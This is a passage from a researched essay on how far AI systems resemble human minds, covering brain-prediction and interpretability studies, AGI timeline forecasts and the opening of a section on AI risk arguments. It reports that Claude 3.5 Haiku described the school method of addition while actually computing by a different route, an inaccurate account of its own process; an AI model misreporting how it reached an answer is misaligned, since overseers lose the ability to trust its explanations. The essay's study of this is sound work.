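A score of 100% means that a simple formula can extract from the model's activations everything that varies predictably in the brain recordings, not that the model does everything the brain does. Since the model and the person receive the same sentences, anything that affects both the activations and the recordings will raise the score, even sentence length. Untrained networks with random connections also scored surprisingly well.

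In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (2024), Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues looked for trivial explanations of LLMs' success at predicting brain activity. Earlier studies had often split their data at random, so sentences read moments apart ended up in both the training and test sets. Brain recordings change slowly, so with this split, a feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted them better than the LLMs did. With a stricter split, sentence length, position in the passage and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of GPT-2 XL's score on one widely used dataset.

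At least part of the likeness between LLMs and the brain is real, though. Greta Tuckute and colleagues (2024) used a GPT model to choose new sentences that should strongly activate or suppress the brain's language areas, and the sentences had the predicted effects in new volunteers. But those areas play little part in reasoning. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) followed models through training and found that their match to the language areas tracked their grasp of grammar more closely than their world knowledge or reasoning. The link between predicting words and matching the brain also weakened once models predicted words better than people do. The brain studies therefore support a real but limited likeness in how LLMs and people represent language, and are much weaker evidence about how either thinks.

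### Do different networks converge?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that capable neural networks are converging on the same representation of the world, whatever their design or data. If so, human brains might be converging on it too, and a machine could come to resemble us internally without copying us.

Huh and his colleagues' main test measures how far two networks agree about which things are similar. They used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each one, they found the picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision network and the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher when compared with vision networks, even though the language models had learned only from text. The best score was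 around 0.16, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The researchers said they didn't know whether to read 0.16 as strong agreement obscured by noise or as weak agreement.

Later results are mixed. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) translated between the internal codes of different text models without learning from matched examples, which would be impossible if the codes had unrelated geometry. Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that some measures of similarity rise simply because networks are larger. After they corrected for this, agreement about which items are near neighbours remained, but most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Sophia Koepke and colleagues (2026) repeated the neighbour test with millions of items instead of a thousand, and agreement fell sharply. The larger test is stricter because a beagle's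 nearest neighbour among a thousand items may be any other dog, while among millions two networks match only if they place the same beagle nearest.

Different networks seem to agree on coarse categories and disagree on detail. Even if two systems represented concepts identically, they could still use different steps to reason with them.

### Something like a global workspace

The best evidence that AI systems handle information in a human-like way comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. The study draws on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. In this theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, mostly outside awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where all these processes can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a reader who doesn't notice their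 brain adjusting their posture and breathing, but can describe an image that pops into their head or a plan to go shopping.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words. An LLM processes text through a stack of steps called layers. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

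J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the list of activations at that layer and h(final) is the list at the last layer, from which the model picks its next word. J measures how a small change at layer ℓ typically affects what the model says, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged over 1,000 texts to remove effects peculiar to one context. Applying J to the activations at any moment gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say. The researchers call the set of activation patterns behind such words the J-space.

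The researchers then altered patterns in the J-space. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Swaps like this changed the answer as intended in 70% of 50 similar prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another experiment, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

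The J-space explained at most about 10% of the variation in activations, yet suppressing it ruined multi-step reasoning while barely affecting performance on multiple-choice questions or judgements of sentiment. This division resembles the one between deliberate and automatic thought in people.

Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, were impressed. Both neuroscientists helped develop the brain version of the theory, so they have some stake in its success. They stress that the structure appeared through training, without anyone building it in, and suggest that a workspace may be a "universal computational solution" for flexible thought.

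They also list large differences between LLMs and humans. A brain sustains a thought by passing signals round in loops, whereas an LLM passes activity through its layers once for each piece of text. An LLM can look back at anything earlier in the conversation, while human working memory fades in seconds. It has no body, and a conversation leaves no lasting trace in its connections. Its workspace also seems to consist of words, though this may be partly because the method used to look for it searches only for words.

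*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a collection Anthropic invited, includes more cautious readings. Patrick Butlin and three colleagues accept that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report. They think more evidence is needed to show that these form a single unified stream, and still more to show the theory's full workspace, which specialised modules compete to enter. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from another company, but took no firm view on whether "global workspace" is the right name. According to axrlab's *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel is harsher, and thinks the study drops most of the theory's requirements except those that come with being able to report something.

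Hoel's objection matters more to whether the model is conscious, on which Gurnee and colleagues take no position, than to whether its design is human-like. The swaps show that the model uses these representations as intermediate steps, whatever they are called. This is a similarity in algorithm, which the brain studies did not establish.

### How an LLM adds two numbers

Addition shows how far the steps can differ even when the answers agree. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. It uses two paths at the same time:

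1. One path estimates the size of the sum, using rough values for the two numbers, and gets something near 92.
2. The other looks only at the final digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. It had learned that explanation from human textbooks but had learned to add some other way, and nothing in training required the explanation to match the method it used.

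The methods should also produce different errors. If the correct answer is 95, someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. An LLM whose rough estimate was 88 would also give 85, but an estimate of 102 would give 105, which forgetting to carry can't produce.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) found another unfamiliar method of addition in three smaller LLMs, which represent numbers partly as positions on circles and add by rotating. On a clock face with ten hours, starting at 6 and moving forward 9 hours ends at 5. A network could get the last digit right this way, though Lindsey's team examined a different model. Tracing is also still unreliable. Lindsey's team said their method gave a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

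People misdescribe their own thinking too. Dehaene and Naccache mention choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly switches the options and people then explain a choice they never made. They suggest that the J-space may have similar limits, and the workspace study gives this some support. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space in order, followed by the answer, 49. But swapping the patterns for small numbers often failed to change an answer, perhaps because the model does basic arithmetic elsewhere. An LLM might therefore go through a long calculation in a human-like order but do each addition in an unfamiliar way, with no access to how it did so.

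### Predicting what people will choose

If LLMs absorb human psychology from text, they should be good at predicting human behaviour. In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B extra training on the results of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 people making over 10 million choices in gambling, memory, learning and other tasks. In almost every experiment, the resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants left out of its training better than psychologists' specialised models did. It also predicted choices well when an experiment's cover story changed from spaceships to magic carpets, and in some tasks outside its training. Although the extra training used no brain data, it also made the model's activations better at predicting human brain activity.

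Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues replied in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025) that predicting choices isn't the same as making them in a human way. Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. It would also output a reaction time of one millisecond, which no nervous system could achieve. McCarthy had used digit span as an example of a task that is trivial for a computer, and Centaur did not show the human limit on it despite being trained specifically to act like a person. The criticism is a little unfair as a judgment of Centaur's predictions, because its makers had not claimed that it would reproduce human limits on every task, but the digit result is strong evidence that the model lacks a human-like memory.

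When Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the task with an instruction to choose option A, Centaur often still gave the answers that participants had given to the original question. It had apparently learned patterns in the data that don't depend on understanding the task. Sarah Schröder and colleagues (2025) reworded moral scenarios so that small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. People changed their judgements much more than LLMs, including Centaur, did.

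Centaur is good evidence that an LLM can learn to match people's choices in familiar kinds of experiment, but because its makers trained it on the behaviour they then tested, it is poor evidence about how LLMs in general work.

### Different mistakes

Marr pointed out that different algorithms fail in different ways, so a system's errors may show how human-like it is. The best-known examples come from older programs that classify images. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) describe pictures that researchers altered too slightly for any person to notice, but that a program labelled as something else entirely. They prefer the explanation Andrew Ilyas and colleagues gave in 2019, that the programs were responding consistently to patterns that help to identify objects but that people can't see.

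Differences between AI systems and people can shrink. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) showed image-recognition networks a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, and the networks usually answered "elephant". People go by shape in about 96% of cases like this. By 2023, ViT-22B, a much larger network from Google, did so in 87% of cases.

LLMs make some errors that people typically don't. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the decoded text was a likely English sentence, and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person following the rule letter by letter would find the two about equally easy. OpenAI's o1, a later model trained to reason, did much better but still showed some of the same bias. This fits Karpathy's view, because the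 error comes from being trained to predict text.

But LLMs also make some very human mistakes. Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) found that LLMs, like people, are more likely to accept a faulty argument when its conclusion is already plausible. Errors that people don't make are evidence that LLMs work by a different mechanism, but shared errors are weaker evidence of a shared mechanism, because LLMs could have learned them from training text, which is full of people making them.

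### Why one scale doesn't fit

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel generalize from this uneven record. They expect AI to remain "strange" both outwardly, because it will act differently from people, and inwardly, because it will use different mechanisms. They expect it to combine superhuman ability at some tasks with failures that few people would make. They therefore reject the idea that AI progresses along a single scale from narrow ability through human level to superintelligence.

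Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any single score for general intelligence depends on how much weight each task gets, and that nobody has a principled way to choose the weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI scores 90 at coding and 30 at learning a job over several months, while a person scores 50 and 80. With equal weights, the person averages 65 and the AI 60. If coding counts double, the AI averages 70 and the person 60. They conclude that neither one bizarre failure nor one brilliant result, such as a high IQ score, can establish whether a system has general intelligence.

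The argument counts against precise claims that an AI is as intelligent as a person, but a single scale of intelligence can still be useful. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024) found that one underlying factor accounted for about 80% of the differences between LLMs on a set of standard benchmarks. A single number therefore ranks LLMs fairly well, and becomes unreliable mainly when people use it to compare an LLM with a human, whose abilities have a different pattern.

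Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think people will probably remain better than AI at some things for as long as the two have different architectures. Uneven abilities alone don't imply this, because a system can be better than people even at its weakest task, just as a decathlete may beat most people in their worst event. Whether an AI reaches that point depends on how fast its weak areas improve. Even if it does, it would pass people on different tasks at different times, so it might never look human-level on every task at once.

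### Human data or a shared problem?

Similarity of algorithm has the strongest support of the five ways a machine can resemble a person, but only for some operations. LLMs hold intermediate ideas in something like a workspace, but they add numbers by a method that schools don't teach. Their large-scale structure resembles the brain's in one function and hardly at all otherwise, and they are made of different material. They learn from things people have produced, but no child reads trillions of words before doing anything else. None of these studies shows that LLMs have human motives. Centaur imitates participants' choices, but that isn't evidence that it wants what they wanted.

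It is hard to tell why the models' algorithm resembles the human one. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that learning systems develop a workspace when they face the right computational problems. But their models learned from text written by people, who have a workspace themselves if the theory is right, and a network might acquire a similar structure by learning to predict that text well. The structure was present before the models were trained as assistants, but the earlier training also used human text, so both explanations remain open. Finding a workspace in a capable system trained without human data would help to decide between them.

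DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself, without any human data. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, by Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2022), found that its activations nevertheless came to represent many concepts that human players use, such as material advantage and threats to the king. It must have got these from the game. However, AlphaZero tried many openings and then narrowed them down, whereas recorded human play began with a few favourites and later branched out. Lisa Schut and colleagues later extracted ideas from AlphaZero that weren't in the human record and taught some of them to four grandmasters. Working on the same problem as people therefore led AlphaZero to many of the same concepts, along with some ideas people hadn't had. Chess may push players towards the same concepts more strongly than everyday life does, however, because it has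 fixed rules and a clear way to win.

Evidence also suggests that LLMs' likeness to people depends partly on human examples and on developers' efforts to preserve it. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning, without first showing it worked examples of human reasoning. Its reasoning improved but became hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language, although this slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero had still started from a model trained on human text, so it shows only a modest drift from human-like reasoning. If developers rely more on rewards for results and less on human examples, later systems may reason less like people than today's do, unless developers accept some loss in performance to keep the reasoning readable.

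## How does the assumption change forecasts of when AGI arrives?

Forecasters who think AGI must copy the brain track progress in microscopy and neuroscience. Those who think a machine needs only as much computing power as a brain track the supply of chips, and those who think today's methods could succeed track what AI systems can already do. Their forecasts differ by decades, partly because they make different assumptions about design.

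### Copying a brain

Of the routes to AGI, emulation must copy a person most closely, but in one respect it is the easiest to plan. Copying a brain requires no theory of how it works, so Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) could specify in *Whole Brain Emulation* what engineers would need: a complete inventory of the brain's parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Researchers can track progress towards that goal, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom saw no clear way to tell how far AI was from success.

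Their roadmap requires three capabilities:

1. **Scanning.** Technicians preserve a brain, slice it and image every slice. Experts at the workshop behind the roadmap mostly thought this needed a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, fine enough to follow the thinnest nerve fibres.
2. **Interpretation.** Software aligns the images, traces each neuron, finds the synapses (the junctions where neurons pass signals) and estimates how each one behaves.
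3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings.

Nobody knows how much detail the copy needs. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. Most of the workshop's experts guessed levels 4 to 6. Level 4 tracks when neurons fire and how synapses change, and level 6 adds chemical concentrations inside the cells. Each finer level requires much more computing power. If smaller-scale details turned out to matter at every level, emulation wouldn't be feasible.

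The roadmap's milestones start with a worm and continue through an insect or snail, a mouse and a larger mammal to a human. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reviewed the progress since 2008. Their shorter web version, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, describes the position for each animal:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | Best models so far |
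|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, in about ten datasets | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for adults | Predict the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex | Detailed pieces of cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Human-scale test runs with simplified neurons |

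Scanning has improved most. The cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. But even at $100 each, reconstructing the neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. Because most of that money would go to human correction, better AI could reduce the total greatly. Recent methods have already cut tracing errors about tenfold.

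Interpretation is probably the hardest part. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but most existing diagrams lack the molecular information that determines how strongly one neuron affects another. Recordings from living animals can fill some of the gaps, but nobody has recorded 95% of the neurons in any animal at once. The best recordings so far cover about 80% of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in the worm. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, so the number of neurons can't be the obstacle there.

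Simulation looks more manageable. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a human brain would take about 10^19 operations per second and one to three petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Memory and the speed of communication between chips are now tighter limits than processing power. Researchers have already run simulations approaching human scale, but these don't reproduce any particular person's brain because there was no scan to supply the details.

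Estimates of when brain emulation will arrive are rough. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) simulated many futures under different assumptions about funding, scanning, neuroscience and computing, and found a significant chance of emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* says it is "likely a few decades away". In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson expected emulations within roughly a century.

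Hanson thought emulations would come first because he expected other routes to take even longer. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own subfields had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries. That extrapolation looks poor after the progress of the past decade, but his estimate of a century for emulation doesn't depend on it, so a person could accept that estimate and still expect AGI much sooner by another route.

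Sandberg and Bostrom had themselves listed the risk that AI would overtake emulation. In 2025 fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* examines some people's hope that emulations could make the transition to AGI safer, which they could do only if they arrived in time.

### The brain as a yardstick for computing power

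Another way to forecast when AGI arrives is to estimate how much computation the brain performs and when AI developers will be able to afford a comparable amount. This method uses the brain only as a measure of computation and leaves the choice of algorithm open.

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the number. The most direct multiplies three quantities:

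- the brain's synapses, about 10^14 to 10^15
- the signals each receives per second, about 0.1 to 1 on average
- the operations a computer needs to represent the effect of one signal, about 1 to 100

Multiplying the low figures together gives 10^13 operations per second, and the high figures give 10^17. A second method takes the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the nervous system that computers can already replace, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third starts from the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit. A brain running on 20 watts can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. The fourth uses the amount of communication between neurons.

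Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. A single high-end AI chip now does about that many. The estimate for simulating a human brain was 10,000 times higher. The two figures come from different methods, but much of the gap is probably the extra computation needed to reproduce the brain's mechanism as well as its results.

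Carlsmith did this work for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, where his colleague Ajeya Cotra used it in her 2020 forecast. She estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She then projected how much computation developers would be able to buy each year, and how much more they could do with it as algorithms improved. The forecast date is when developers can buy enough computation, given those better algorithms, to train transformative AI. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander reports her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

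Cotra had no direct way to know how much training would be enough, so she took a weighted mixture of guesses from biology, which she called anchors. One counted all the computation in the nervous systems of every animal in evolutionary history. The anchors with the most weight asked what it would cost to train a neural network about as powerful as the brain. The cheapest anchor was the computation in a single human lifetime:

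10^15 operations per second × 10^9 seconds (about 32 years) = 10^24 operations

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or twenty times as many. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and wasn't AGI.

If Carlsmith's central figure is about right, training an LLM with as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime isn't enough to produce AGI. By that estimate, people use a twentieth of the computation used to train GPT-4 and still learn to do things it couldn't, so they must have a better algorithm, better data or a better starting point. The estimate also implies that chips would no longer be the main obstacle for anyone who could build a machine that learned as efficiently as a person.

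LLMs could still become AGI, because a less efficient method may work with more computation. GPT-4 doesn't refute Cotra's forecast, because she gave the lifetime anchor only about 5% of the weight. The anchor also leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain before birth, which an artificial network has to get some other way. The estimate of lifetime computation is uncertain too. At Carlsmith's upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second, a lifetime comes to 10^26 operations, five times as many as GPT-4 used in training.

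### What went wrong with the anchors

Cotra's median of 2052 now looks late to most forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander thinks her basic picture was right, since AI did improve through more computation at a fairly steady rate. Her main mistake was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She relied on one paper about image classifiers, an easy task by then, and expected efficiency to improve by about 30% a year. Epoch's later figures show it roughly tripling each year. Computing also grew faster, so effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) grew 10.7-fold a year rather than the 3.6-fold she had expected.

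Alexander describes the distance to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. At 3.6-fold growth a year, covering that distance takes about 22 years, and at 10.7-fold it takes less than 12. In 2023 Tom Davidson added a term for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model in 2025, the model gave 2030.

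Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI risk, had objected to the whole method in 2021. He argued that brains and machines use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost useless for estimating the amount the other needs. He added that nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power a brain uses. He pointed to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the brain's computing power to predict that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010. Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did, because he thought that if existing methods needed until the 2050s, someone would probably find a better one first.

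One reply is that Cotra's model doesn't require a machine to compute like a brain. Her anchors span many orders of magnitude, and she allowed for better algorithms. Alexander adds that progress since 2020 has been smooth and measurable in the way she assumed, without the paradigm shift that Yudkowsky seemed to predict.

The reply defends forecasting from trends in computation well, but it gives much less support to the comparison with the brain. AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody knows whether the anchors were accurate. The brain figure also affects the forecast less than it appears to. With effective computation growing 10.7-fold a year, an anchor 1,000 times too low would make the forecast wrong by only about three years. Yudkowsky may therefore be right that the brain is a poor guide to how much computation AGI needs, even though Cotra's method gives a plausible date when used with better growth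 rates.

### Forecasts from measured AI progress

In the third approach, forecasters measure how AI systems are improving and estimate when they will reach some level of ability, without reference to the brain. One popular measure is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

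The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, built its first model on this measure. The model predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for this arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

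By August the group had become less satisfied with time horizons, because nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an Automated Coder. The AI Futures Project now puts the most weight on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's estimates for a simple version of the model are:

- uplift today: 2
- uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives: 20
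- time for the quantity (uplift − 1) to double: 5 months

The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of roughly spring 2028. A third method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and all three give similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods extrapolate from the same recent boom and the forecasters set many of the inputs by judgement. They acknowledge they may have leaned unconsciously towards the answers they already believed.

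The forecasts people quote for "AGI" use quite different tests:

| Forecast, 2026 | What has to happen | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April | An Automated Coder arrives | Mid-2028 |
| Kokotajlo, August | An AI equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Before about early 2029 |
| Metaculus, July, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests including a Turing test, a maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
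| Metaculus, July, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder Turing test and further tests, including assembling a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May | An AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| The institute's superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |

Kokotajlo's August date comes from a reader's comment on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median was less than two and a half years away. Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and superforecasters are people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute's panel also put the chance of AGI before 2100 at only 80%. Half of that probability falls before 2050, which implies a chance of roughly 40% by then.

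Different definitions explain some of the spread, such as the four-year gap between forecasts on the two Metaculus questions. They can't explain why Kokotajlo and the institute's experts differ by about two decades, since matching top experts at virtually everything is at least as demanding as beating a 90th-percentile professional. Those forecasters mainly disagree about whether and how quickly recent progress will continue. Kokotajlo's group also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down.

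Within the group, Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident, and lowered it to 60%. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November the group had shortened its timelines again after new evidence from METR. He thought the group was now too confident about 2027, and put the chance that AI could fully automate AI research that year below 50%, though "not so far under".

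The technologist Ramez Naam thinks these extrapolations are badly wrong. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the real tasks that AI completes are much shorter. At OpenAI, the length of these tasks also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or Kokotajlo's scenarios predict. The data could understate what AI can do, because staff may not give it the longest tasks it could manage. But work inside a company is closer than a benchmark to what AGI would have to do, so Naam's evidence is a good reason to put more probability on later dates.

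Trend forecasts don't need a theory of the brain, but they do assume that successors to today's designs can keep improving until they reach AGI. If AGI requires some human-like ingredient that these designs lack, the trend will flatten before it gets there, and forecasters may see no sign of this in the data until it happens.

### Why requiring a human-like design usually means a later date

AGI arrives when the first route to it succeeds, so ruling out some routes can make the date later or leave it unchanged, but can't make it earlier. If someone gives LLM-based systems a 50% chance of becoming AGI by 2035 and human-like designs an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%. If they then became convinced that AGI must be human-like, they would rule out the LLM-based systems and their estimate would fall to 10%.

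Requiring a human-like design also changes which evidence matters to a forecast. Progress in LLMs no longer brings AGI much closer, unless it helps neuroscientists or produces methods that such a design could use. Forecasters have to look instead at progress in the fields the design depends on, which have fewer people and less money than LLM research, and whose hardest problems nobody knows how to solve.

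How much the assumption delays a forecast depends on how closely the forecaster thinks AGI must resemble a human mind. A missing human-like ability delays AGI by decades only if it is also very hard to engineer. Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist and co-founded Google DeepMind, thinks today's models still lack several human abilities, including continual learning and reliable memory. Yet Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he now expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. In December 2025, he said it could be five to ten years away.

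Although a human-like design generally implies a late and gradual arrival, AGI could come early and suddenly if someone discovered the brain's main learning algorithm without copying a brain. The hardware to run it may already exist. A thousand chips at 10^15 operations per second each would perform the 10^24 operations of a human lifetime in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Jacob Cannell makes a similar argument in the comments on his essay *Brain Efficiency*. He thinks that roughly 1,000 graphics chips could run roughly 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, so only knowledge of the algorithm is missing.

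The 12-day estimate is optimistic because it holds only if the chips run at full speed and engineers can divide the learning among them. If each moment's learning depended on the moment before, a single learner running at human speed would still need decades. Engineers would also fail many times before getting a new algorithm to work. But those problems might take months or a few years to overcome, which is short compared with the time needed to scan a human brain.

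Steven Byrnes, who expects brain-like AGI, argued in 2025 that a small group could go from an unimpressive system to a vastly superhuman one with little further research. Forecasts based on current trends would give little warning of this, because such a system might do nothing remarkable until researchers added its last important component. Brain emulation would probably give more warning, since researchers would expect to emulate a mouse before a person.

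It is also hard to predict when a breakthrough like this would happen. If the chance of finding the algorithm were a constant 2% a year, the median date would be about 34 years away, but there would still be an 18% chance of finding it within ten years.

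## Does the case for AI risk assume that machines will be like us, or unlike us?

People who disagree about what AGI would try to do often accuse each other of treating machines as people. Those who fear AGI argue that only someone who imagines it as human would expect it to be kind by default. Their critics reply that anyone who expects it to want power makes the same mistake. Both accusations could be correct, since they concern different traits.

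### A small dot on a large map

*The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, argues that AIs could be very different from us and from each other. Yudkowsky pictures a map of all possible minds on which every human who has ever lived fits into a tiny dot. Humans share a brain architecture because members of a species that reproduces sexually can't differ too much. AIs have no such common inheritance, and two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. Yudkowsky therefore calls "What will AIs do?" a trick question. People tend to answer it by imagining what they would do in the machine's place, which tells them mostly about human minds.

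Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that building a mind involves a billion yes-or-no choices. That would allow 2^1,000,000,000 possible designs, a number about 300 million digits long. Each design is another chance for the claim that every possible mind has some property to be false, and for the claim that at least one has it to be true.

The number of possible designs is a good reason to doubt claims about all minds, but it doesn't determine how common a property is. If a property depends on one of the billion choices, half of all designs have it. If it requires twenty choices to go a particular way, about one in a million do.

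The number of possible designs also doesn't indicate which ones developers will build. A novel has perhaps 500,000 characters, and almost every possible string of that length is gibberish, but published novels are readable because authors don't choose letters at random. AI developers don't choose designs at random either, and for now they mostly start by training systems on human writing.

Yudkowsky's stated moral is only that people should stop generalising over all minds. Arbital adds that people can still discuss what most minds would be like, and that even if most designs have some bad property, a designer may be able to find an unusual one without it. The same caution applies to pessimists, since "any AGI would seek power" is a claim about all minds.

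### Intelligence and final goals

Nick Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), where he argued that high intelligence is compatible in principle with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Predicting what an action will lead to is useful whatever the agent's goal is. A chess program that can find the best move could find the worst one if a programmer reversed the sign of its scores. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, would plan equally well for any reward.

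Some philosophers reply that a sufficiently rational agent would discover moral truths and act on them. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker makes the more modest objection that it is absurd to imagine an AI clever enough to transform the world that still misunderstands what people asked it to do. Today's LLMs are evidence for his point about understanding, since they usually grasp what a loosely worded request means. But an agent can understand a purpose without sharing it, just as people use contraception even when they know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children.

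Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021) think the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. They argue that an AI would need general intelligence to outmanoeuvre humanity, including the ability to reflect on its goals, but that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for skill at choosing means. This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes an AGI would pursue a fixed goal without ever examining it. However, an AGI that did examine its goals would need standards to judge them by, and those might not be human ones.

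The thesis removes one reason for expecting AGI to be benevolent, but it gives no reason to expect hostility, because almost any goal is possible, including a good one.

### Where the wish to dominate comes from

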